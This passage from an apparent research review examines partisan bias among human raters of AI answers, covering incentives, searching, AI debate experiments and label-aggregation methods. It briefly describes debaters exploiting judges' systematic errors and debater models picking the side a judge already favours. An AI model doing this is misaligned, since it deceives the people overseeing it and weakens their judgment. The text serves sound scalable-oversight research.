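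Sharing links brought the parties closest together overall, but large panels predicted journalists' judgments better when each rater had searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who read the same few links made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. They suggest having raters search for themselves and also see links that people with other politics have found.

Seeing the other side's links could matter because people may look for information in partisan sources. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes an experiment in which people could choose news sources while answering factual questions. They chose partisan sources just as often when they were offered money for correct answers.

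Some of the apparent benefit of searching may have come from the searchers being more diligent. Only 28% of the workers whom Resnick and colleagues assigned to search got through the qualifying stage, compared with 41% of those assigned no research. The searchers also rated articles weeks or months after publication, when more information was available. A rater checking an AI answer about yesterday's news would have less information to find.

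The workers got $1 per article for either research task and 50 cents for skimming. Matching one journalist therefore cost about $4 with searching or without research. Matching three cost about $16 with searching, while $27 worth of ratings without research wasn't enough. But research is slow. If a developer wanted 100,000 answers checked once each, five extra minutes per answer would add more than 8,000 hours of work. Requiring searches is more practical for contested claims than for everything a rater sees.

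### Paying for accuracy

Searching mainly helps people who have seen different evidence. Payment mainly discourages cheering for a party, though it may also make people think harder.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked Democrats and Republicans about economic facts such as the unemployment rate, in national surveys in 2004 and 2008. George W. Bush was president, so a Republican who underestimated unemployment made a congenial error, meaning one that favored their own party, and a Republican who overestimated it made an uncongenial one. Without payment, 39.6% of answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial, a difference of 11.5 points. Offering $1 or $2 for each correct answer almost halved the difference, to 6.1 points. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points.

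*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result from separate experiments. According to Prior and colleagues, payment in those experiments cut the gap between the parties by slightly more than half, and the gap shrank further when people were also paid to admit that they didn't know. So some partisan answers come from people who know they are guessing. Annotation tasks that force a choice between two answers would record such guesses as judgments.

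Money may not be necessary. In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues told some people that it was "really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can". The difference between congenial and uncongenial errors was 9.9 points with no encouragement, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal. Payment and the appeal seemed only about half as effective when the questions mentioned President Bush, although this could be due to chance.

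News headlines are closer to what AI raters judge than the unemployment rate is. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged eight true and eight false political headlines. A bonus of up to $1 for accuracy reduced partisan bias by about 30%. In the first experiment, people offered the bonus accepted 52% of the true headlines that went against their politics, compared with 38% without it. The bonus had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, whether or not they suited people's politics. Paying raters for accuracy would therefore help them accept unwelcome facts, but it might not stop them from believing false claims that suit their politics.

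In the second experiment, some people first earned money for predicting which headlines their own party would like, and then got the accuracy bonus as well. They were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who got no bonus. This is a reason not to ask AI raters how popular an answer would be just before asking whether it is accurate.

Paying people for accuracy reduces partisan bias less when the claims are unfamiliar. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) turned 20 little-known findings from academic journals into short messages and reversed half of them to make them false. With 10 cents at stake on each message, payment removed about a third of the partisan bias. With $1.50 at stake, it removed only about a fifth, although mistakes cost people an average of $7.20 in lost bonuses.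 People kept most of their bias even when they could avoid any loss by declining to call a message true.

These people seem to have sincerely believed their answers. This is a problem for AI oversight because a model can produce claims that no rater has seen before, and raters are likely to judge such claims by how well they fit the raters' existing beliefs.

### What payment rewards when the answer is disputed

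A bonus rewards agreement with the answer key. On a question about the unemployment rate, that is nearly the same as rewarding accuracy. But Rathje and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had decided which answers were correct, so participants had a reason to predict the fact-checkers' verdicts.

Suppose raters are paid for matching fact-checkers, and a conservative rater thinks a claim is probably true but expects that fact-checkers called it false. That rater, like a liberal with the same expectation, can expect to earn more by answering "false". The partisan gap on that claim then disappears, even if the fact-checkers were wrong. In that case, payment has replaced a partisan error, which a balanced crowd might have cancelled out, with an error that both parties share.

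This probably explains only part of what payment did in the headline experiments. Few participants reported that the bonus led them to give answers they didn't believe. Rathje and colleagues also tried an unpaid appeal, which raised acceptance of true, uncongenial headlines by 63% as much as the bonus did. However, the appeal promised people feedback on their accuracy, so they may still have had the fact-checkers in mind. Its effect on overall partisan bias was also not statistically significant.

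Answer keys can also go out of date. One of Stein and colleagues' messages was about a decline in the number of undocumented migrants, which had been true some years earlier but no longer matched the recent trend. This doesn't affect their main result, because they measured how differently liberals and conservatives judged each message, regardless of the right answer. But anyone paid for correct answers could have lost money by knowing the recent trend.

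A developer could limit these problems by paying bonuses only on claims with dependable answers, such as plain falsehoods and official statistics, and mixing them in with the rest so that raters can't tell which claims count toward the bonus. But developers most need raters' judgment on claims without dependable answers. For those claims, asking raters to be accurate has a practical advantage, since nobody has to decide in advance what is correct.

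### Exchanging estimates

Showing raters what other people think gives them more information, but it could also make a one-party group more extreme. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, tested this with questions that usually divide the parties. According to Inverse, people in two online experiments answered the questions before and after seeing estimates from others in their own party. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports that the exchange made the groups more accurate and brought the two parties closer together.

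When people hear only from their own side, their average estimate can still improve if those with better estimates hold on to them more firmly. Suppose unemployment is 5% and four members of the opposition guess 5, 7, 9 and 11, an average of 8. If all four move halfway towards the average, the average stays at 8. If the person who guessed 5 doesn't move and the other three do, the average falls to about 7.6. If instead only the person who guessed 11 doesn't move, it rises to about 8.4.

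Exchanging estimates therefore helps only if more confident people are also more accurate, and partisans can be confident but wrong. Becker stressed that the participants had a reason to be accurate, and said that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. People answering to support their party might hold most firmly to the estimates that favor it most.

The structure of the group also matters. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that the effect of communication depends on both how much a few people dominate the network and how the initial estimates are distributed. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated people who cared only about accuracy. They found that communication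 could polarise these people, and that the effect grew with the size of the network.

Raters should probably exchange probabilities rather than true-or-false verdicts, which look the same whether a rater is 51% or 99% sure. In the experiment in *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, people saw either their peers' true-or-false votes on a story or their peers' estimates of how likely it was to be true. People of every political orientation were more likely to revise their judgments in the right direction when they exchanged probabilities.

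### Discussing the evidence

Discussion lets people exchange reasons as well as estimates. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017), which covers English-language Wikipedia, is the largest study of political discussion among people who produce factual text. The researchers inferred editors' politics from how much they had written for articles on American liberalism and conservatism, then compared the political mix of each article's editors with the article's quality, as scored by software.

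Articles whose editors were more politically mixed scored higher, especially articles about politics. These editors argued at greater length, focused on fewer issues and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as neutral point of view. Teams balanced between liberals and conservatives also had fewer toxic outbursts. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political diversity among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength, so the pattern may not be limited to the United States.

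Shi and colleagues report that a one-unit increase in political diversity multiplies the odds of a higher quality rating for political articles by about 19. They measure diversity as the variance of editors' scores on a scale from −1 to 1, so one unit is the full difference between a team with identical politics and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would multiply the odds by about 1.12.

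Even this smaller effect may not come from diversity, because editors choose which articles to work on, and an article that is already prominent and well developed may attract people from both sides. The measure of editors' politics was also rough. Among 28 people, its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the party they reported in a survey. A quality score also does not measure accuracy, since a thorough article can still contain errors.

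If discussion helps, its rules may be part of the reason. Wikipedia editors who disagree can demand a source or point to a policy. Without such rules, the outcome of an argument between two raters in a chat window might depend only on which of them is more persistent.

### Selecting and training raters

Developers already screen their raters, so they could easily choose more accurate ones, but a test of accuracy can also select for party. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, unpaid liberals judged 10.9 of the 16 headlines correctly and unpaid conservatives 9.3, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. If a developer gave a similar test to equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and kept the top quarter of all scorers, about 73% of the remaining raters would be liberals, assuming scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width.

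That is slightly more lopsided than the 70/30 crowd in the earlier example, which clearly favoured the larger camp's claims. The screened raters might each lean less strongly than average, which would reduce the imbalance. But screening may also improve accuracy only a little, since choosing people with more political knowledge hardly improved the crowds studied by Allen and colleagues and by Godel and colleagues.

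Selecting raters for their agreement with journalists may favour one party. In Resnick and colleagues' study, seven liberals who had searched for evidence could match a panel of three journalists, while 18 conservatives who had also searched couldn't match a panel of two. The researchers say they can't tell whether the liberals were more expert or shared the journalists' political lean. In either case, a developer who selected raters this way would get mostly liberals.

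Selecting the top scorers within each party would keep the pool balanced. Some of the selected conservatives would score lower than liberals who were not selected, but that matters less if the two groups' errors offset each other.

Prior and colleagues found that more knowledgeable people gave more correct answers. But unless they were paid or asked to be accurate, their answers also leaned further towards their own party than less knowledgeable people's did. A developer who selects evaluators for knowledge should therefore also stress accuracy.

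There is less evidence about training. Resnick and colleagues cite research in which two 75-minute sessions taught students to check a source by looking up what other sites say about it, as journalists do. The students searched and reasoned better afterwards, though this doesn't establish that training reduces partisan error. Teaching a method seems safer than drilling raters on correct verdicts, because raters would also learn any partisan bias in the verdicts.

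### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they reduce partisan error, strongest first. The order would be different if they were ranked by how well they suit annotation work, where people usually judge items alone, quickly and for a fixed fee.

| Remedy | Evidence | Fit to paid annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment or an appeal for accuracy | Several randomised experiments, with smaller effects on unfamiliar claims | An appeal fits almost any task, but payment needs an answer key |
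| Searching for evidence | One large randomised study, with no clear gain in accuracy on political articles | Good for contested claims, too slow for every item |
| Exchanging estimates | Randomised experiments, with results that depend on the group | Awkward, because several raters must judge the same item in rounds |
| Selecting or training raters | Little direct evidence, and selection can tilt the pool | Easy to add to existing screening |
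| Open discussion | Observational studies of volunteers | Poor, except for a small number of important disputes |

For annotation, having raters search for information is probably the best of these changes. It gives them information they lack, which paying them can't do, and the links they paste let a developer check the sources behind each judgment. An appeal to accuracy costs almost nothing, so a developer could add one to the same instructions. Resnick and colleagues didn't test that combination, and it would be worth trying on AI answers.

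## Does AI debate help a judge who already has a side?

Debate between AI systems made people more accurate in two experiments, but neither tested whether it reduces partisan error. In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge, usually a person, decides which is right. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer. In the experiment closest to politics, debate raised accuracy about equally for COVID-19 sceptics and for people with mainstream beliefs, but this doesn't show whether either group became less inclined to accept claims that suited its views.

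### What debate assumes about the judge

People who search for evidence alone may choose sources from their own side. In a debate, they also see the opposing case. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so the honest side usually wins.

Debate works only if the judge weighs both cases fairly. Suppose a judge initially gives a true but unwelcome claim a probability of 0.2. The case for the claim has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the case against it has a ratio of 2 in the other direction, so together they favour the claim by 5 to 1. A fair judge's odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 0.56, and the verdict changes to "true". If the judge instead discounts the unwelcome case, treating its ratio of 10 as 2, the two cases cancel out and the probability stays at 0.2. Debate may therefore do little to correct judges who discount evidence they dislike, though it can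 correct those who just haven't heard it.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate in 2018, describes it as a way to speed up a much larger evaluation. The judge examines only the points that the debaters choose to dispute, instead of every step of an argument. A judge who is consistently wrong about some kinds of question could reach the wrong answer even after examining every step, so a faster method would not help.

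*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, looks for ways around such errors. It assumes that judges are wrong on only a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. A low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough, because a debater defending a falsehood gains by steering the debate towards the questions judges get wrong. Even if judges are wrong on only 2% of ordinary questions, they could be wrong on many of the questions that decide debates. Partisan errors would be convenient targets because knowing a judge's party makes them easier to predict.

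As a remedy, the institute proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule a limited share of the judge's answers. The claim then wins only if the argument for it would survive that many mistakes. The design is theoretical, and to set the limit a developer would need a rough idea of how often judges are wrong. Estimating this for contested claims requires answers that both sides have reason to trust.

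Factors unrelated to politics or evidence can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in a study of 369 participants that presentation alone shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

### Sceptics and mainstream believers

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the rest were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge first called a claim true or false, then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy and judged it again. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, which could cite both accurate web pages and misinformation. Judges could question the advisers but had no access to the scientific articles behind the answers. In consultancy, the adviser argued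 for the right answer only half the time.

There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by about seven points in debate, so these results don't show that debate mostly helps people whose beliefs are already mainstream. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When changes in accuracy are compared instead of final scores, the sceptics' advantage from debate over consultancy shrinks to two points.

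Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

Confident judges were harder to correct. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, a third of those who were at least 70% confident changed to the right one after a debate, compared with 62% of those who were less than 40% confident. Partisans who feel sure of a claim may be similarly hard to persuade.

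### Was there a partisan error to correct?

The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates. This suggests that either scepticism caused few mistakes on these claims or mainstream beliefs caused about as many. Both beliefs could cause mistakes, since a sceptic might wrongly accept that hydroxychloroquine works and a mainstream judge might wrongly reject the finding that cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. But other claims favour neither group, such as one about how flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses. Rahman and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for claims that suited each group's beliefs.

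An overall gain in accuracy can leave partisan error unchanged. The rater in the earlier example accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones when they are congenial, but 60% and 20% otherwise. After a debate, the rater might accept 87% of true congenial claims and 33% of false ones, and 67% and 13% of the rest. Accuracy would rise from 70% to 77%, about as much as in the experiment, but the rater would still accept congenial claims 20 percentage points more often.

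The researchers also tested whether the effect of debate, compared with consultancy, depended on the judge's beliefs. They found no significant interaction (p = 0.13). The estimate was imprecise, so the result does not show that debate works equally well for both groups.

Practice and the selection of judges may account for part of debate's advantage over consultancy. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges' initial accuracy was similar in the two stages, so the selected judges probably didn't know much more about COVID-19 than the full group, but they may have been better at questioning an AI system.

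Partisanship also differs from beliefs about COVID-19 because it can include loyalty to a party and hostility to its opponents. Debate might have less effect on those feelings than on beliefs about a virus. The researchers recorded whether judges were liberal, moderate or conservative, but they did not report how debate affected each group.

### A test with newer models

In the closest follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. They analysed judgments by 507 people in five experiments on scientific and technical subjects such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Each person then judged a more specific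 claim that fitted one of the two statements, read a debate about it and judged it again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate experiment and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in consultancy. Chance could explain the difference between the two groups' final scores, so the case for debate depends on how much people improved. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below 50%.

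Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with the wrong general belief, though they were still wrong more often than right. This gain was not statistically significant on its own after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Debate seems to have done more than create doubt, because accuracy also rose among people who began with the right belief, from 61.7% to 70.2%. If debate had only made people abandon their beliefs and guess, that group's accuracy should have fallen toward 50%.

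Majority votes did not solve that problem. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into panels of three. Accuracy rose from 19.4% to 41.7% in panels where most members had started with the wrong general belief, and from 66.7% to 83.3% in panels where most had started with the right one. Letting people discuss the claim after the debate added nothing.

These results support the finding that debate helps people judge facts, and show that it can work with a stronger debater. They are weaker evidence about politics. The researchers chose unfamiliar subjects partly because they thought politically polarised topics often lack an objective answer. Few people have a stake in whether supersonic aircraft exist, and participants' average confidence before the debates was only 58 on a 100-point scale. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies missing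 information, and less when it has to overturn a belief.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the personal details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and had it judge debates in character. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that persona judges could help supervise advanced AI systems.

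The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but apparently no better at making the same mistakes as the people it was imitating. If a human who is right 70.1% of the time and an AI judge that is right 78.5% of the time made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims. The persona judges agreed with the humans on 66.1%. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with them on 67.9%, although unrelated mistakes would have produced only 58% agreement at its lower accuracy. A developer who used persona judges to represent Republicans and Democrats might get good answers without learning how either group would respond.

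Carro and colleagues' results show how unpredictable assigned beliefs can be. They told several models to hold the wrong general belief and then had them judge the same kind of debate that people had read:

| Judge with the wrong general belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
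| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned view may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognize a strong argument. This makes it hard to learn from such judges whether debate can change a partisan's mind. AI judges without personas avoid this problem, but they may have political leanings of their own.

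### Trusting the model too much

Recchia and colleagues studied a different bias, people's tendency to believe an AI system because it is usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. The model alone was 75% accurate.

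Their second experiment was the one described earlier, in which people checked GPT-4's answers online. Half of the 106 participants also got a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. The list didn't help either. Participants who got it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. Ten people who worked without any AI answers also scored 73%.

Arguments for both sides did help in one situation. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, participants who read both arguments were more accurate than those who did not. The model also persuaded them less overall. Talking to it multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about three, compared with about five for the other group. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance, so it should be confirmed in another experiment. If the result holds, the benefit is important because oversight is meant to catch the model's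 errors.

The two arguments here didn't respond to each other, as they would in a full debate, and that exchange may matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports two preliminary tests on programming problems in which AI judges heard from two independent advisers, each defending its own answer. Adding the second adviser had no detectable benefit in one test and made the judge less accurate in the other.

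Judges can reach the same wrong verdict by trusting the model or by favouring their party, but these errors need different remedies. Judges who trust the model lean towards whatever it says, so Democrats and Republicans who trust it make the same mistakes, and a balanced crowd can't cancel them. Partisan judges lean towards the answer that suits their side, so Democrats and Republicans lean in opposite directions. Assigning the debaters' sides at random can hide the model's own opinion from a trusting judge, but a partisan judge can still see which answer favours their party.

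Consultancy may have hurt Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges because they trusted the consultant. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. People who accept mainstream science may also be more willing to believe a fluent consultant that cites sources. Part of what debate corrected in this group may therefore have been too much trust in the consultant rather than attachment to their own beliefs.

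The two biases may also combine. Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators may guess what a model would say without being told, and lean towards that answer. Since Americans of both parties see most models as favouring Democratic views, a Republican judge might assume that the debater on the liberal side represents the model's real opinion and discount it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Debate's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with. If a consultant is designed to be right half the time, a judge who always trusts it will be right only half the time. An ordinary AI assistant instead gives the answer it rates most likely to be correct. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always accepts its answer will be more accurate than the people who judged debates in either experiment, but will never catch a mistake. Experiments should therefore include an adviser that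 chooses its own answer, and report judges' accuracy separately for cases where the adviser is wrong.

### How to test debate on partisan error

A direct test would recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and give them contested claims whose answers are well established. The claims should include true and false ones that favour each party. Researchers would randomly assign people to a debate, an adviser that chooses its own answer, or the same evidence without arguments. They would mainly measure how much more often people accept claims that favour their own party than claims that favour the other, and whether debate narrows that gap more than the adviser or the evidence alone does.

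The evidence-only group matters because debate might help simply by providing information. Carro and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment on controversial issues, by Li Shi and others, debates among several AI characters changed people's beliefs no more than a conventional presentation of retrieved information. But the debates seemed to offer some protection to people especially prone to bias.

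Researchers should also assign each debater a side and not tell it the judge's party. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose which side of a moral or other subjective question to defend before an AI judge. The models tended to pick the side the judge would favour, as suggested by its description, even when they had previously taken the opposite view. A system that did this with human partisans would tell them what they already believed.

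The experiment would have to be larger than existing ones. In the earlier example of a slanted false claim, 57% of one party and 34% of the other accepted it, a gap of 23 points. If debate halved this gap, researchers would need about 2,300 judgments, split between debate and one comparison group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 11 minutes each, the average in Rahman and colleagues' study, that is more than 400 hours of judging. Researchers would need even more judgments if each person judged several claims, because one person's answers tend to be related. With 448 judgments per group, as in that study, they could reliably detect only a reduction of about 18 points or more, which is most of the gap.

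## Can statistical weighting correct a partisan majority?

Statistical weighting can correct a partisan majority only if the developer has information besides the raters' verdicts, such as the right answers to a few disputed claims. Without it, the best-known method gives the most weight to whichever camp is larger. Newer methods record how the camps disagree but don't determine which camp is right.

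### Weighting raters by reliability

A plain vote counts careful and careless raters equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Their example was patient records, where the true response is often unavailable. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips for boredom and engagement, describes it in four steps. Applied to claims, they are:

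1. Estimate the right answer to each claim from the raters' labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those answers to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates settle.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for step 3, which in simpler notation is

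P(answer is k | labels) ∝ π(k) · θ₁(z₁ | k) · θ₂(z₂ | k) · …

Here π(k) is the share of claims whose right answer is k, z₁ is the first rater's label, and θ₁(z₁ | k) is how often that rater gives that label when the right answer is k.

Suppose three raters judge whether unemployment rose last year. Two are right 60% of the time and say "true", while the third is right 95% of the time and says "false". If half of all claims are true, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.009 for "true" and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076 for "false". The claim therefore has an 89% probability of being false, although most raters called it true.

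The method can find reliable raters because they agree with each other more than careless raters do. Two people who are each right 95% of the time, and who make their errors independently, agree on about 91% of true-or-false claims. If they are each right only 60% of the time, they agree on 52%. Reliable raters can therefore stand out even when they are a minority.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in a simulation of people assigning products to those categories. With five expert and seven mediocre raters, the method recovered 88.7% of the right labels, and majority voting recovered 85.4%. The gap was larger, 88.1% against 79.4%, when raters' error rates depended on the right answer and two of the twelve raters were wrong more often than right. But the simulation did not include a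 majority that made the same mistakes.

### Seven raters with the same error

Suppose ten raters, seven from camp A and three from camp B, judge 100 claims. All ten are right about 60 of the claims. On the other 40, camp A's raters give the wrong answer because it suits their camp, and camp B's give the right one. For simplicity, each rater has a single error rate instead of separate ones for true and false claims.

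A majority vote in step 1 gives the wrong answer to all 40 disputed claims. Step 2 then gets the raters' reliability backwards:

| Raters | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven from camp A | 60% | 100% |
| Three from camp B | 100% | 60% |

Step 3 gives the seven even more weight, and further rounds change nothing. A better starting point wouldn't solve the problem, because the method is designed to find the error rates that make the observed labels most probable, and these labels are more probable if three raters are unreliable than if seven are. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method's reliance on agreement between raters as "a popularity contest for labels".

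Multiplying the θ terms is valid only if raters err independently, meaning that, given the right answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. That assumption fails here. Suppose seven raters say "true", three say "false", and each is right 70% of the time. If all ten judge separately, the probability that the claim is true is 97%. If the seven just repeat one party talking point and the three judge separately, the seven votes count as only one, and the probability falls to 16%.

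The method can also fail to detect partisan error in a balanced pool of raters. The rater in the earlier example accepts congenial claims 20 percentage points more often than uncongenial ones. When the two are equally common, that rater accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A member of the other party with an equally strong opposite bias accepts the same percentages. Dawid and Skene's method would give both raters the same error rates and the same weight, although they lean in opposite directions on every claim. A developer could estimate separate error rates for claims that favour each party, but would still need some way to tell which party was wrong.

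Accounting for item difficulty doesn't help either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes an extension called GLAD, in which a rater's chance of being right depends on the rater's ability and the item's difficulty. But GLAD assumes each item is equally difficult for all raters, whereas a contested claim can be easier for one camp than the other.

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) simulated a crowd in which most raters were wrong more often than right, and tried to recover the gap between two groups' true rates of positive labels. Majority voting failed, but Dawid and Skene's method succeeded "to some extent". This is only weak evidence that the method can overcome a bad majority, because reversing every label would leave the size of the gap unchanged.

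### What known answers can repair

A few claims with known answers can correct the seven-to-three example. Suppose the developer knows the answers to 20 of the 100 claims, 12 undisputed and eight disputed. Each of the seven gets 12 right, and each of the three gets all 20. To avoid treating anyone as infallible, the developer adds one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to each score, which gives estimated accuracies of 59% for the seven and 95% for the three. The next time the camps disagree, the formula favours the three by about 700 to 1. The method now supports the right side, although that figure is too high because the three share a camp and may make the same mistakes.

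The correction works only if some of the 20 known answers are for disputed claims. If all 20 were for undisputed claims, every rater would get a perfect score and the seven would still win. The known answers to disputed claims also need to favour each side about equally often. If they all favoured camp B, its members could score well through partisanship alone.

Such answers are hard to find, because fact-checkers' verdicts are most dependable on plain falsehoods, which people of both parties may reject. A modest lean is also too small to detect with only a few claims. If a rater is right 70% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 claims has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the developer knows the raters' parties, pooling scores within each party would make the estimate more precise.

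### Picking the surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that can overrule a majority without using any known answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In one of the paper's studies, most people wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said "no" expected to be in the minority. "No" got more votes than people predicted on average, so the rule picked it.

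Suppose that 40% of people say a contested claim is true, but the average prediction was that 25% would. The claim counts as false under a majority vote but true under the surprisingly popular rule.

To see why this could be right, suppose that the evidence would lead 40% of people to say "true" if the claim is true, but only 10% if it is false. Everyone knows these figures and initially gives the claim a probability of 3/7. By Bayes' theorem, those who say "true" now give it a probability of 0.75 and those who say "false" give it 1/3. Their predictions mix the two possibilities accordingly:

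| People's own answer | Share of people | Predicted share saying "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 40% | 32.5% |
| "False" | 60% | 20% |
| Average | | 25% |

If the claim were false, only 10% would say "true", and the average prediction would be about 21%, so the rule would pick "false". *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the theorem behind this, which is that with two possible answers, the average prediction lies between an answer's vote share if it is right and its vote share if it is wrong.

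Asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with the same votes and the same confidence but different right answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

The tests of the rule covered 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. None of the topics was politically contested. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% in the general knowledge study, the only one that recruited people through MTurk. In that study, the average predictions mostly fell between 40% and 60%, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

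Later tests on forecasting found smaller gains. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked 309 people to predict the winners of 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections. The surprisingly popular rule got 88 right and a majority vote got 87. Among people who did well on a test of political knowledge, the rule scored 91 and the majority 87.5, with ties counting as half. Among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable, the rule did worse than the majority, 79 to 85.

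The rule can overturn a large majority because of a very small difference between actual and predicted support. In *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi describe an American football game in which 22% of people backed the Cleveland Browns. On average, people had predicted that 20% would, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost. Over the season's 256 games, the rule did slightly worse than a majority vote.

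### Misjudging the other camp

The theory assumes that people can predict how others would vote if the claim were true and if it were false, but partisans may not know the other camp well enough to do this. *Do we know others' visual liking?* found that people overestimated how many others shared their liking for particular cars and chairs. If partisans do the same with political claims, the rule will tend to favour the minority.

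Suppose that a share *s* of people say "true" out of party loyalty, and everyone else says "false" for the same reason. Each camp overestimates its own support by *e*. The average prediction for "true" is then

*s*(*s* + *e*) + (1 − *s*)(*s* − *e*) = *s* − *e*(1 − 2*s*).

When *s* is below one half, the average prediction is always less than *s*, so "true" is surprisingly popular whether or not the claim is true. For example, if *s* is 40% and *e* is 15 points, the average prediction is 37%. The same mistake would help in the seven-to-three example, where the minority is right, because the rule would pick the minority's answer. But it would also overturn a majority that was right.

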